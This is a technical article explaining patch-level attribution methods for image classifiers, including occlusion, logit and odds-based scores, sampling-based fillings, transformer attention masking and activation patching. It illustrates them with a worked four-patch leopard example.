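# Patch-level attribution for image classifiers: occlusion, logit, information and Shapley explanations compared

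## What a patch attribution measures

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as leopard, tiger and car. Patch-level attribution explains the classifier's prediction for one picture. It divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and gives each a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Together the numbers form an attribution map, usually displayed as a heatmap over the picture. A pathologist might want to know which regions of a tissue slide led to a tumour score, and an engineer which part of a photograph set off a defect detector. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) names both as uses for its method.

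A patch's contribution can be defined as the drop in probability when the patch is covered, a change in the classifier's raw score, an amount of information in bits, or a share of a total divided among all the patches. These definitions can rank the patches of the same picture differently.

### Logits, probabilities and odds

A forward pass runs the classifier once on one image and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number and means little on its own.

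A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(class) = exp(logit of the class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The probabilities add up to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if another's falls. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

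The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p / (1 − p). A class with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Odds and their logarithm are useful when a probability is close to 1, because a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is a small change in probability but roughly doubles the odds.

### A four-patch example

The following toy classifier is small enough to work out by hand. It has three classes, and its picture has four patches.

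| Patch | Content | What it adds when visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spotted flank | 3 to the leopard logit, shared with patch 2 |
| 2 | spotted leg | 3 to the leopard logit, shared with patch 1 |
| 3 | cat face | 2 to the leopard logit and 2 to the tiger logit |
| 4 | striped cloth | 1 to the tiger logit |

"Shared" means that spots count once, so the leopard logit gets 3 if patch 1, patch 2 or both are visible. The car logit is always 0.

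With the full image, the leopard logit is 3 + 2 = 5 and the tiger logit is 2 + 1 = 3. Softmax then gives:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 5 | 148.41 | 148.41 / 169.50 = 0.876 |
| tiger | 3 | 20.09 | 20.09 / 169.50 = 0.118 |
| car | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 169.50 = 0.006 |

The odds of leopard are 148.41 to 21.09, or about 7 to 1. With no patch visible, all three logits are 0 and each class has a probability of one third.

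Which patch matters most for "leopard" probably depends on what "matters" means. The spots add the most to the leopard logit, but either spotted patch can supply that amount without the other. The face has no substitute, but it raises the tiger logit exactly as much as the leopard logit. The cloth adds nothing to the leopard logit, yet it lowers the leopard's probability somewhat by raising its rival's logit.

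### Why patches and not pixels

One reason to use patches instead of single pixels is computing time. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a method that alters one pixel at a time needs a forward pass for each. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that this can take up to several hours per image, and that a common solution is to use masks of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, there are only 196 regions to test.

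Patch attributions are also easier to interpret than single-pixel ones. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) were surprised to find that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on a large network. But they found it hard to interpret which pixels counted for a class and which against it. Larger windows gave a clearer picture, although very large ones blurred the map. They settled on windows of 10 by 10 pixels for ordinary photographs. They chose this size by eye, using three networks of the time, so it may not be the right size elsewhere.

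Vision transformers already divide images into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this family of classifiers, which applies the architecture of language models to images and treats patches the way a language model treats words. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares of side P, gives N = HW/P² patches. For a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel squares, that is 224 × 224 / 256 = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a code for the patch's position. It also puts one extra learned item, the classification token, at the start of the sequence. After the last layer, the network computes the logits from the state of that token. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, there are 1,000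 logits.

The 16-pixel grid is still in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tests its attribution method on two vision transformers, one with 16-pixel patches and one with 32-pixel patches.

Older convolutional networks have no built-in grid of this kind, so the user has to draw one. Danese and colleagues start with a 16-by-16 grid for every image size, which makes a patch 14 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 512 pixels wide in an 8,192-pixel one. A patch that large can be too coarse to locate a small tumour, so on large images they add a search that repeatedly subdivides the regions whose removal changes the output most.

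The attention layers in a vision transformer compute a weight for every pair of patches. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) advises against using these weights as an attribution map, because attention is one component in a long sequence of nonlinear operations, and a patch that receives much of it need not change the prediction much. The paper instead removes patches and measures how the output changes, as can be done with any classifier.

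### Three choices behind every score

Many explanation methods remove part of the input and measure how the model's output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods do this, although many of their inventors had described them in quite different terms. Three choices specify each method: how it removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results.

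Most classifiers cannot accept an image with a missing patch, so removing a patch means choosing what to put in its place: zeros, grey, a blurred copy, or content generated by another model. Vision transformers allow a cleaner option, because masking the patch in the attention layers makes the network ignore it. The toy classifier needs no replacement, because hiding a patch just removes its points.

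The measured output can be the probability of one class, its logit, its log-odds, or the model's error against the true label. Together, the removal method and the output define a value function, which assigns one number to each set of visible patches. In the four-patch example, with the leopard logit as output, the value is 5 for all four patches and 0 for none. With the leopard probability as output, the values are 0.876 and 0.333.

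A patch attribution measures something different depending on whether it explains the classifier's output before or after the softmax. Zintgraf and colleagues did both for the same elephant photograph. Before the softmax, the maps for the three top-scoring kinds of elephant looked alike, since the same features support all three. After it, the ears stood out because they separate one kind from the others. Both kinds of map are valid, but only the second shows why the classifier favors one class over the others.

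The summary is necessary because the value function is far too big to look at. Four patches can be visible or hidden in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and 196 patches in about 10⁵⁹. The simplest summary removes one patch from the full image:

score of patch i = value(all patches) − value(all patches except i)

The opposite approach adds a single patch to an empty image. A third approach fits a regression to the classifier's outputs for many random masks. The Shapley value averages a patch's contribution over all orders in which the patches could appear.

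The names "occlusion", "logit", "information" and "Shapley" refer to different choices in computing a score, not to four competing methods. "Occlusion" and "Shapley" specify how the effects of removing patches are summarized, while "logit" and "information" specify which output is measured. None of the rows below specifies how patches are removed.

| Score | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|
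| Occlusion score | any, often the class probability | full image minus image without the patch |
| Logit change | logit of one class | same |
| Logit difference | logit of one class minus the logit of a rival | same |
| Weight of evidence | log-odds of one class | same |
| Pointwise mutual information | log-probability of one class | same |
| Information gain | divergence of all class probabilities from those of the full image | same, with the sign reversed |
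| Shapley value | any of the above | average over all orders of revealing the patches |

A Shapley value can therefore be defined on logits, and an occlusion score can be expressed in bits. Published methods combine the columns in different ways. Zintgraf and colleagues fill one patch at a time with samples that fit its surroundings and measure the change in log-odds. In their work on vision transformers, Covert and colleagues mask attention and compute Shapley values on the class probability, whereas *Bridging Human and Model Attention* defines its Shapley values on the logit. Danese and colleagues replace each masked patch with its average colour and fit a regression that predicts the logit from random masks.

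Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices of old ones. In a shorter paper of the same year, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, they call every unused combination a viable new method. But not all of these combinations are necessarily meaningful. Their analysis favours removing a part by averaging over what it could have been, given what remains, because they find that only this kind of removal is consistent with the rules of probability. A score in bits is hard to interpret if the removal breaks those rules.

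Later work keeps the general idea but changes the choices. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) also has three. It keeps the model behaviour but replaces the other two with a way of splitting the model's function into parts that depend on particular sets of features, and a set of coefficients for adding those parts up. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also include methods that use gradients from inside the network. They count five choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For Shapley methods, they consider the value function often the most consequential choice. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical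 rankings. Readers cannot tell what a heatmap's colours mean unless the choices behind it are stated.

### Explaining the prediction is not finding the object

An explanation of a classifier's output has to account for every patch that affects that output, even one that is not part of the object. In the four-patch example, the cloth is not part of the animal but does affect the output. Many people judge an attribution map by whether it highlights the right thing in the picture, and a map that met this standard would colour the flank, leg and face but leave the cloth blank.

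Real classifiers rely on such things too. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes one that recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright watermark. Roughly one in five horse images in its dataset, PASCAL VOC, carried the watermark, and the classifier failed on horses without it. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adapted the experiment to another kind of model and found that it also relied on the watermark. In some images, the bars and fences around the horses scored higher than the horses did. A map that highlights the watermark correctly shows what the classifier relied on, even though it doesn't locate the horse.

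Watermarks are an extreme case, but backgrounds in general carry a signal. *Noise or Signal* (2020) showed that models can classify accurately from the background alone, and that a background from the wrong class can cause errors. Parts of the object itself may also count against the correct class. In a photograph of a cockatoo that Zintgraf and colleagues analysed, the bird's face supported "cockatoo" but parts of its body counted against it, most likely because the network treated white plumage as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf.

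Researchers often score attribution maps against hand-drawn outlines. The Pointing Game, for instance, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that such measures record agreement with an annotation rather than what the model's output depends on. Its case study uses a set of brain scans in which information outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type.

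Danese and colleagues tested occlusion on 100 image crops around tumours against a control map that ignores the classifier and only marks a bright spot in the middle of the picture. The control separated tumour from other tissue with a score of .681, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Occlusion, which uses the classifier, scored .568. On two sets of industrial photographs, occlusion beat the centre spot, .769 to .688 and .823 to .671, so it can be useful for locating things. The tumour result reflects where tumours sit in those crops more than how well either map explains the classifier. It also doesn't show whether occlusion missed evidence the classifier used or correctly picked up evidence outside the tumour outline.

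## Occlusion and the removal of a patch

Occlusion covers one patch of an image, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new output from the original to score the patch. Choosing what to cover the patch with is difficult, because the classifier processes the cover as part of the image.

### The sliding grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion to test whether a network that labels photographs correctly has located the object or relies on the scene around it. They moved a grey square across a test image and mapped the probability their eight-layer ImageNet classifier assigned to the correct class at each position of the square. Low values on the map mark the regions the classifier relies on.

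One of Zeiler and Fergus's three examples shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top-scoring class was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball in view. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature inside the network responded to text on the car, while the class probability depended most on a wheel. Someone who looked only at the network's internal activity would have picked the wrong part as the basis for the classification. The examples support Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion that the model localises objects, but three images are too few to establish how often it does.

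Most later work plots the drop in probability, so that important patches get high scores. For patch i and class c:

occlusion score of patch i = p(c, full image) − p(c, image with patch i removed)

A positive score means that removing the patch makes the class less likely. A negative score means that the patch counts against the class.

### Patch size and stride

The stride is the distance the square moves between one position and the next. A square of side k that moves across an image of side n with stride s has

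((n − k)/s + 1)²

positions, and each needs a forward pass. A 16-pixel square with a stride of 16 covers a 224-pixel image in 14² = 196 positions without overlap. Halving the stride to 8 gives 27² = 729 positions, and a stride of 1 gives 209² = 43,681. With overlapping squares, each pixel belongs to several positions and needs some way of combining their scores, such as an average. The map then looks smoother, but each measurement still concerns a whole square.

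A patch score does not show which pixels inside the patch contributed to it. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) criticise patch occlusion because giving every pixel the score of its patch can credit a pixel with an effect in which it plays no part.

A small square may hide too little to affect the prediction much, whereas a large one hides several features at once and can't separate their effects. Zintgraf and colleagues found that the results for different window sizes were not simple averages of one another, so the map for large squares is not just a blurred version of the map for small ones. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, used 8 by 8 patches throughout but noted that the best size differs between images. In their photograph of a dowitcher,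 a wading bird, larger patches gave a more readable map, on which the beak and face stood out.

### Patches that replace or need each other

The four-patch example shows why removing patches together can have a very different effect from removing them one at a time. The scores below come from unrounded probabilities.

| Removed | Leopard logit | Tiger logit | Leopard probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
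| nothing | 5 | 3 | 0.876 | |
| patch 1 (spotted flank) | 5 | 3 | 0.876 | 0 |
| patch 2 (spotted leg) | 5 | 3 | 0.876 | 0 |
| patch 3 (cat face) | 3 | 1 | 0.844 | 0.032 |
| patch 4 (striped cloth) | 5 | 2 | 0.946 | −0.071 |
| patches 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.259 | 0.616 |

Occlusion ranks the face first and gives both spotted patches a score of exactly zero, because each can substitute for the other and removing one changes nothing. Without any spots, the probability of "leopard" falls to 0.259 and the classifier's answer becomes "tiger". Reading the zeros as "not used" would therefore miss the feature that decides the prediction.

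If one rule changes, so that the spots add 3 to the leopard logit only when the flank and the leg are both visible, the full image has the same probabilities as before. Removing the flank now takes 3 off the leopard logit and lowers the leopard probability to 0.259, so the flank scores 0.616. The leg also scores 0.616. Removing both patches lowers the probability by the same 0.616, because the 3 points can be lost only once. Occlusion therefore gives each patch full credit for the same effect, and the two scores add up to 1.232, even though a probability can fall by at most 1.

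One rule explains both results. Deng and colleagues split a network's output into the effects that each part of the input has on its own and the interaction effects that arise when several parts occur together. They prove that occlusion gives each part its own effect plus the whole of every interaction it belongs to. Their example is a scene classifier whose "study room" score is

3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

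where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the score is 5. Removing the book costs 5, removing the desk costs 2 and removing the lamp costs 2, so the occlusion scores add up to 9.

The leopard's spots fit the same scheme. In the original toy classifier, their contribution to the leopard logit is

3 × flank + 3 × leg − 3 × flank × leg

The interaction is negative because spots count only once. Occlusion measured on the logit gives each patch 3 − 3 = 0. In the altered classifier, the contribution is 3 × flank × leg, and occlusion gives each patch 3. Deng and colleagues hold that a faithful method should distribute each interaction exactly once among the parts involved. Unlike occlusion, the Shapley value meets this requirement.

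An occlusion score is still correct, but it measures only how the output changes when one patch is removed and everything else stays. Errors arise when someone adds the scores up or treats a zero as proof that the classifier does not use the patch.

### Filling the gap with a colour or a blur

The simplest replacement for a patch is a single colour, such as grey, which is popular, black or the average colour of the dataset. Yi and colleagues object that in most photographs no colour stands for missing information. Black does mean that nothing is there when a handwritten digit has a black background, but a grey pixel in a photograph indicates something grey. A uniform square also adds four straight edges that were not in the picture. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions an early variation by Zhou and colleagues, who in 2014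 covered regions with random pixel values instead of one colour. This replaces the flat area with noise, which is hardly more natural.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) addresses the resulting distortion, called missingness bias. According to the paper, the risk arises whenever a model that wasn't designed for missing data is evaluated on part of an input. The proposed remedy, MCal, calibrates the model's predictions and does not address how to fill the removed patch. It works with any model whose logits are available, but corrects only missingness bias, so other biases in the model or data remain. The paper leaves open how missingness bias varies with the architecture and the variety of the training images.

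Blurring a patch applies a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in colour and brightness and removes fast ones, such as edges and texture. Fong and Vedaldi used it for explanations in 2017. A blurred patch usually blends into its surroundings better than a grey square, but it keeps some of the original content. If someone blurs a leopard's flank, the spots disappear and a tan area remains, so a classifier that relies on the coat's colour may hardly react. The score then measures the contribution of only the fine detail that the blur removes. A stronger blur removes coarser detail too and gives a different score.

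### Filling the gap with samples

A different approach is to try many possible contents for the patch and average the results. If the classifier's output is p(c, image), its output without patch i becomes

p(c, without i) = sum over possible contents of [probability of that content × p(c, image with that content in patch i)]

The averaging is meant to represent not knowing what the patch contains. Everything then depends on the probabilities assigned to the possible contents.

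A simple way to fill a removed patch is to copy the same location from another photograph, which Zintgraf and colleagues call marginal sampling. Each replacement is a piece of a real picture, but it ignores the surroundings, so the middle of a saxophone may be filled with a square of grass or sky.

Conditional sampling uses only contents that fit the surroundings. Computing those probabilities for a whole image would be infeasible, so Zintgraf and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. They assume that a pixel depends mostly on a small neighbourhood around it, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. Their method, Prediction Difference Analysis, works as follows:

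1. Choose a window of 10 by 10 pixels, the inner patch, and place an outer patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw new contents for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the pixels of the outer patch that remain.
3. Run the classifier with the new contents. Do this for 10 samples and average the 10 class probabilities.
4. Compare the average with the original probability, using the weight of evidence (the change in log-odds), and add the result to every pixel in the window.
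5. Move on to the next window. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that contained it.

The outer patch has 196 pixels and the inner patch 100, so each sample depends on just 96 surrounding pixels, a frame two pixels wide. The normal distribution can describe typical colours and how strongly pairs of pixels vary together, but not the shape of an eye or a feather.

When a 10 × 10 window moves one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border lies in 100 windows, and its final score is the average of those 100 measurements. A 224 × 224 image has 215² = 46,225 windows, so taking 10 samples for each requires about 462,000 forward passes. On a graphics processor, Zintgraf and colleagues needed on average 20 minutes per image with the convolutional network AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. They used 10 samples because they saw no significant difference with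 more.

In their comparisons, conditional sampling produced finer maps that concentrated more on the object, while marginal sampling gave high scores to parts of the saxophone that were easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. They used conditional sampling for the rest of the paper. They made these comparisons by eye on a small set of pictures, and a map that concentrates on the object doesn't necessarily show more accurately what the classifier responds to.

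### The ptarmigan

Yi and colleagues found a case in which these samples seem to give a badly wrong result. VGG19, a 19-layer VGG network, classified a photograph of a bird as a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with samples from the normal distribution lowered the probability to 0.19, and replacing part of the background in the same way lowered it to 0.16. The background patch therefore gets the higher occlusion score, 0.28 against 0.25.

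Their explanation is that the samples look nothing like a photograph. The classifier learned from natural images, and its probabilities fall when an image is unlike them, so even an unimportant patch can get a high score if its filling looks odd enough.

PatchSampler is a neural network trained on the classifier's own training images to produce better fillings. It receives the 24 by 24 pixels around an 8 by 8 patch and assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values of red, green and blue. The method usually draws 8 samples per patch. With these fillings, replacing the ptarmigan's background no longer changed the prediction much, and the map centred on the bird.

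They also compared fillings on 5,000 ImageNet images, using maps of pointwise mutual information, their score in bits. When they deleted pixels in order of score, the class probability fell faster for maps made with PatchSampler than for those made with normal samples, noise, black or the patch's average colour. It fell only slightly faster than for maps made with CA-GAN, an existing network for filling holes in pictures. CA-GAN's fillings look realistic, but it produces only one for each hole, so the results can't be averaged over several fillings.

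PatchSampler uses one neural network to help explain another, which makes the explanation less transparent. Yi and colleagues think this is acceptable because anyone can look at the fillings and judge whether they are plausible.

### Masking patches in a transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need replacement pixels for a hidden patch. Patches influence one another only through attention, where a softmax turns raw attention values into weights. Covert and colleagues set the raw values for a hidden patch to a large negative number in every attention layer. The softmax then gives the patch a weight of practically zero, so it passes nothing on to the other patches or to the classification token.

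The network may still behave strangely, since it was trained only on complete sets of patches. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier on masked images. For each training image, they pick a random number from 0 to 196 and leave that many randomly chosen patches visible. They train the copy to match the original classifier's predictions for the full image by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions.

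The copy has no access to the hidden patches, so the best it can do is average over their possible contents. Covert and colleagues show that a perfectly trained copy would return the original classifier's expected prediction given the visible patches. Conditional sampling estimates the same quantity using many fillings, while the copy computes it in one forward pass.

Several ways of removing patches were compared on natural photographs, bone X-rays and pictures of pets. Patches were deleted at random, and the resulting prediction was compared with the one for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods changed the prediction only slightly, whether or not the network had been fine-tuned. With more patches missing, the methods without fine-tuning changed it more. Networks fine-tuned with masked attention showed the smallest changes at every level of removal,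 and networks fine-tuned with zeros in place of the missing patches did about as well. The training therefore seems to matter more than how the patch is hidden.

Occlusion removes one patch out of 196, or half a percent of the image, which is well within the range where most methods worked. Fine-tuning probably matters more for explanations that hide many patches at once. But the occlusion score of a single patch is often small too, so a small distortion can change which of two patches ranks higher.

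Fine-tuning also means that the resulting map describes the fine-tuned copy, and it describes the original classifier only as far as the two agree. Training a classifier with random masks from the start avoids this problem, but that doesn't help explain an existing classifier that was trained without them.

### Should the filling look natural?

The argument for realistic fillings has four steps:

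1. An occlusion score should measure the loss of the patch's content and nothing else.
2. Classifiers learn from natural images, and an image with a grey or noisy square is unlike them.
3. Class probabilities fall on such images, whatever the patch contained.
4. An unnatural filling therefore produces a score that mixes the lost content with a reaction to an odd image.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. If the reaction were equally strong everywhere, it would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. The ptarmigan example suggests that the reaction can be strong enough to reverse a ranking, though this is one picture and one convolutional network. Covert and colleagues' results suggest that vision transformers react much less to a few missing patches, so the argument may be stronger for older networks than for current ones.

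The opposing argument starts from what the classifier uses:

1. A faithful map gives a high score to any patch that the classifier relies on.
2. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a good generator often puts back much the same content as it took out.
3. If the content is much the same, the output hardly changes, however heavily the classifier relies on the patch.
4. A patch can therefore get a low score just because its neighbours give it away.

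Suppose the toy classifier bases its 3 points for spots on the flank alone, not the leg. Covering the flank lowers the leopard probability from 0.876 to 0.259, a score of 0.616. If a generator fills in the flank instead, 9 of its 10 samples contain spots, because the spotted leg is still visible and animals with spotted legs generally have spotted flanks. The average probability is then 0.9 × 0.876 + 0.1 × 0.259 = 0.814, and the flank's score drops to 0.062. That is a tenth of the earlier score, even though the classifier depends on the flank as much as before. If all 10 samples had spots, the score would be zero.

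Supporters of realistic fillings accept steps 2 and 3. Zintgraf and colleagues state that under conditional sampling a feature has to be both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. They see this as an advantage because predictable pixels are redundant. Yi and colleagues add that single pixels are extremely predictable and larger patches less so, which is one of their reasons for scoring patches. With a realistic filling, a patch's size therefore also affects its score by making its content easier or harder to guess.

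The disagreement is about step 1 of the second argument. A predictable patch should get little credit when we want to know what information it adds to the rest of the picture, but not when we are checking which pixels the classifier depends on, because then the flank in the last example would be the right place to look for a fault. A better generator brings the score closer to measuring the information a patch adds, but no closer to measuring how much the classifier depends on the patch.

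This affects how much we can conclude from the ptarmigan example. The prediction barely changed when PatchSampler's fillings replaced the background. That would happen if the classifier ignores the background, but also if it uses the background and PatchSampler filled in similar background. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the background had an influence, though it does show that the normal samples caused a large drop that a plausible filling does not.

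Fine-tuning on masked images doesn't avoid the problem either. An ideal fine-tuned copy returns the expected prediction given the visible patches, so hiding a predictable patch has the same effect as filling it in with a perfect generator. Masking attention in the original classifier avoids this averaging, but the inputs may again be unfamiliar to the classifier.

Filling a patch with a grey square tends to overstate the patch's importance, since a high score may only reflect the classifier's response to the square. Plausible fillings tend to understate it. A high score with them is good evidence that the classifier responds to the patch, but a low score may only mean that the patch was easy to predict. Using both kinds of filling takes more computation, but differences between their scores are informative.

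### Replacing activations instead of pixels

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) changes the activations inside a vision transformer instead of the image's pixels. In a vision transformer, each patch has its own list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. The method runs the classifier once on the image and once on a blank white picture, and stores the activations from both runs. To score a patch, it inserts the patch's activations from the real image at the same position in the blank run, then lets the computation continue to the end. The resulting class score is the patch's score.

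Activation patching tests how far a patch can support the prediction without the rest of the image, whereas occlusion tests whether the prediction survives without the patch. The toy classifier has no internal layers, but showing it one patch at a time illustrates the difference. The flank or the leg alone gives a leopard logit of 3 and a probability of 20.09 / 22.09 = 0.909. The face alone gives a probability of 0.468 and the cloth 0.212, compared with 0.333 for an empty picture. The spotted patches, which occlusion scored at zero, now score highest.

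Inserting raw patches has the opposite weakness, because it gives no credit to patches for an effect they produce only together. In the altered classifier, where the spots count only if both patches are visible, inserting either the flank or the leg alone leaves the leopard probability at 0.333. Inserting activations is meant to reduce this problem, because activations from the full image already include information that attention has passed between the patches.

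The choice of layers determines how much information the patches have exchanged. Izadi and colleagues measured attention inside the networks and found that patches of the same object mostly attend to each other in the early and middle layers. In later layers, attention to the background grows and activations become less specific to a location. The team therefore replaces activations from the first layer up to two thirds of the network's depth. They replace a block of 3 by 3 patches at a time, centred on the patch they are scoring, because a single patch among so many blank ones often gave too weak a signal. Using black, white, the average colour or noise for the blank picture gave similar results.

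The method was tested on 500 ImageNet images with four large transformers. The deletion test removes the regions with the highest attribution scores first and tracks the class score, which should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the same regions first, so the class score should rise quickly. The table compares the method with ten published methods on insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, where higher is better.

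| Classifier | Activation patching | Inserting pixels into a blank image | Best of the ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 13.88 | 22.79 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 31.47 | 30.97 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 29.62 | 28.51 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 31.17 | 35.77 |

Activation patching scores best on three of the four networks, and a gradient-based method called Libra IxG+ scores best on the fourth. The values in the pixel column are the paper's insertion scores minus its deletion scores. The paper prints lower differences for this method, from 10.63 to 22.16, which don't match its separate insertion and deletion scores. If the separate scores are right, the benefit of working inside the network ranges from about 17 points on ViT-L/16 to about 2 on DeiT3-L/16, and is smaller than the printed differences suggest.

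Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that their design is largely specific to transformers. They applied it to four convolutional networks, but its lead over removing pixels was small, for instance 49.24 to 47.45 on ResNet-50. They also concede that a blank run with a few foreign activations doesn't follow the normal distribution of activations. They report no harm from this in practice, but it means that the problem of unnatural inputs now occurs in the network's activations instead of the pixels.

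After two thirds of the layers, the activations at a patch's position contain information from other patches, which is why they are used. A high score shows that evidence for the class is present at that position by that layer. That evidence may have come partly from pixels outside the patch, so the score can't replace a test that removes the patch itself.

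## Scores based on logits, odds and probabilities

A patch can be scored by comparing the logits for the full image with the logits for the image without the patch. There are at least four such scores, and for the same patch, one can be large while another is zero.

### Four scores for the same removal

In these formulas, c is the class to explain, r is a rival class, z is a logit and p is a probability. A prime (z′, p′) marks a value after the removal.

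| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability drop | p(c) − p′(c) |
| Logit change | z(c) − z′(c) |
| Change in the logit difference | [z(c) − z(r)] − [z′(c) − z′(r)] |
| Weight of evidence | log₂ odds(c) − log₂ odds′(c) |

Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square maps use the probability drop as their score. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) still uses it, measuring the drop in the correct class's probability after replacing the darker pixels in a 5 by 5 window with the average colour. Danese and colleagues use the logit change and call it a "score difference". Weight of evidence comes from a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which Zintgraf and colleagues extended to image patches. With this score, a patch gets 1 bit if removing it halves the odds of the class, and −1 bit if removing it doubles them.

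Papers use the term "logit difference" both for the logit change, which compares one class across two forward passes, and for the gap between two classes in a single pass. The second meaning is common in research on language models. *Conversations* (2025) defines it as the logit of a desired word or word fragment minus the logit of a prominent undesired one. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same subtraction to find which parts of a vision transformer favour one way of completing a shape over another. To score a patch with a logit difference in this second sense, you measure how much the gap changes when the patch is removed.

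For "leopard" in the four-patch example, with "tiger" as the rival, the scores are:

| Removed | Probability drop | Logit change | Change in leopard–tiger difference | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flank or leg alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat face | 0.032 | 2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| striped cloth | −0.071 | 0 | −1 | −1.33 |
| flank and leg together | 0.616 | 3 | 3 | 4.33 |

Removing the face lowers the leopard logit from 5 to 3 and the tiger logit from 3 to 1. Each logit falls by 2, but the gap between them is still 2, so the face does not help separate leopard from tiger. The probability of "leopard" falls slightly because the logit of the third class, car, stays at 0 while both cat logits fall. The probability of "car" rises from 0.006 to 0.042, and most of that increase comes from the probability of "leopard".

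Removing the cloth changes only the tiger logit, which falls from 3 to 2. The leopard logit stays the same, so the logit change for "leopard" is 0. The gap between the two logits widens from 2 to 3, and the odds of "leopard" rise from about 7 to 1 to almost 18 to 1. The other three scores are negative because the cloth counts against "leopard", an effect the logit change doesn't reflect.

### The choice of rival

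The face scores 0 when the rival is "tiger" and 2 when the rival is "car". The cloth scores −1 against "tiger" and 0 against "car". Both sets of scores are valid because "why leopard and not tiger?" and "why leopard and not car?" are different questions. An ImageNet classifier has 999 possible rivals for each class, so a map of logit differences is hard to interpret unless its caption names the rival.

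Weight of evidence avoids the choice by combining all the rivals into one. In natural logarithms, the log-odds of a class are

ln odds(c) = z(c) − ln(sum of exp(z) over all other classes)

For the full image, this gives 5 − ln(e³ + e⁰) = 5 − 3.05 = 1.95. Without the face, it gives 3 − ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 3 − 1.31 = 1.69. The difference is 0.26, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 converts it to 0.38 bits.

The largest rival logit dominates the sum, so weight of evidence usually behaves much like a logit difference against the runner-up. With two classes, there is only one rival and the two scores are the same apart from the unit. If the toy classifier had no "car" class, the face would score exactly 0 bits and the cloth −1.44 bits, which is −1 divided by 0.693. Weight of evidence also matches the logit change, apart from the unit, when a removal changes no rival's logit. Removing both spotted patches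 lowers the leopard logit by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, so the weight of evidence is 3 / 0.693 = 4.33 bits.

### Logits have no fixed zero

Adding the same number to all the logits changes neither the probabilities nor the differences between the classes' logits. If the number is the same for every image, it also cancels out of the logit change, because it is present before and after a patch is removed. But a number that depends on the image's content may change when the patch is removed, and the logit change then includes that difference even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

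Suppose the cloth, when visible, adds 4 to all three logits on top of its usual 1 for "tiger". The full image then has logits of 9, 7 and 4, while the logits without the cloth are still 5, 2 and 0. The cloth's logit change for "leopard" rises from 0 to 4, twice the face's score, although the altered classifier gives the same probabilities as the original for every combination of patches. The other three scores stay the same.

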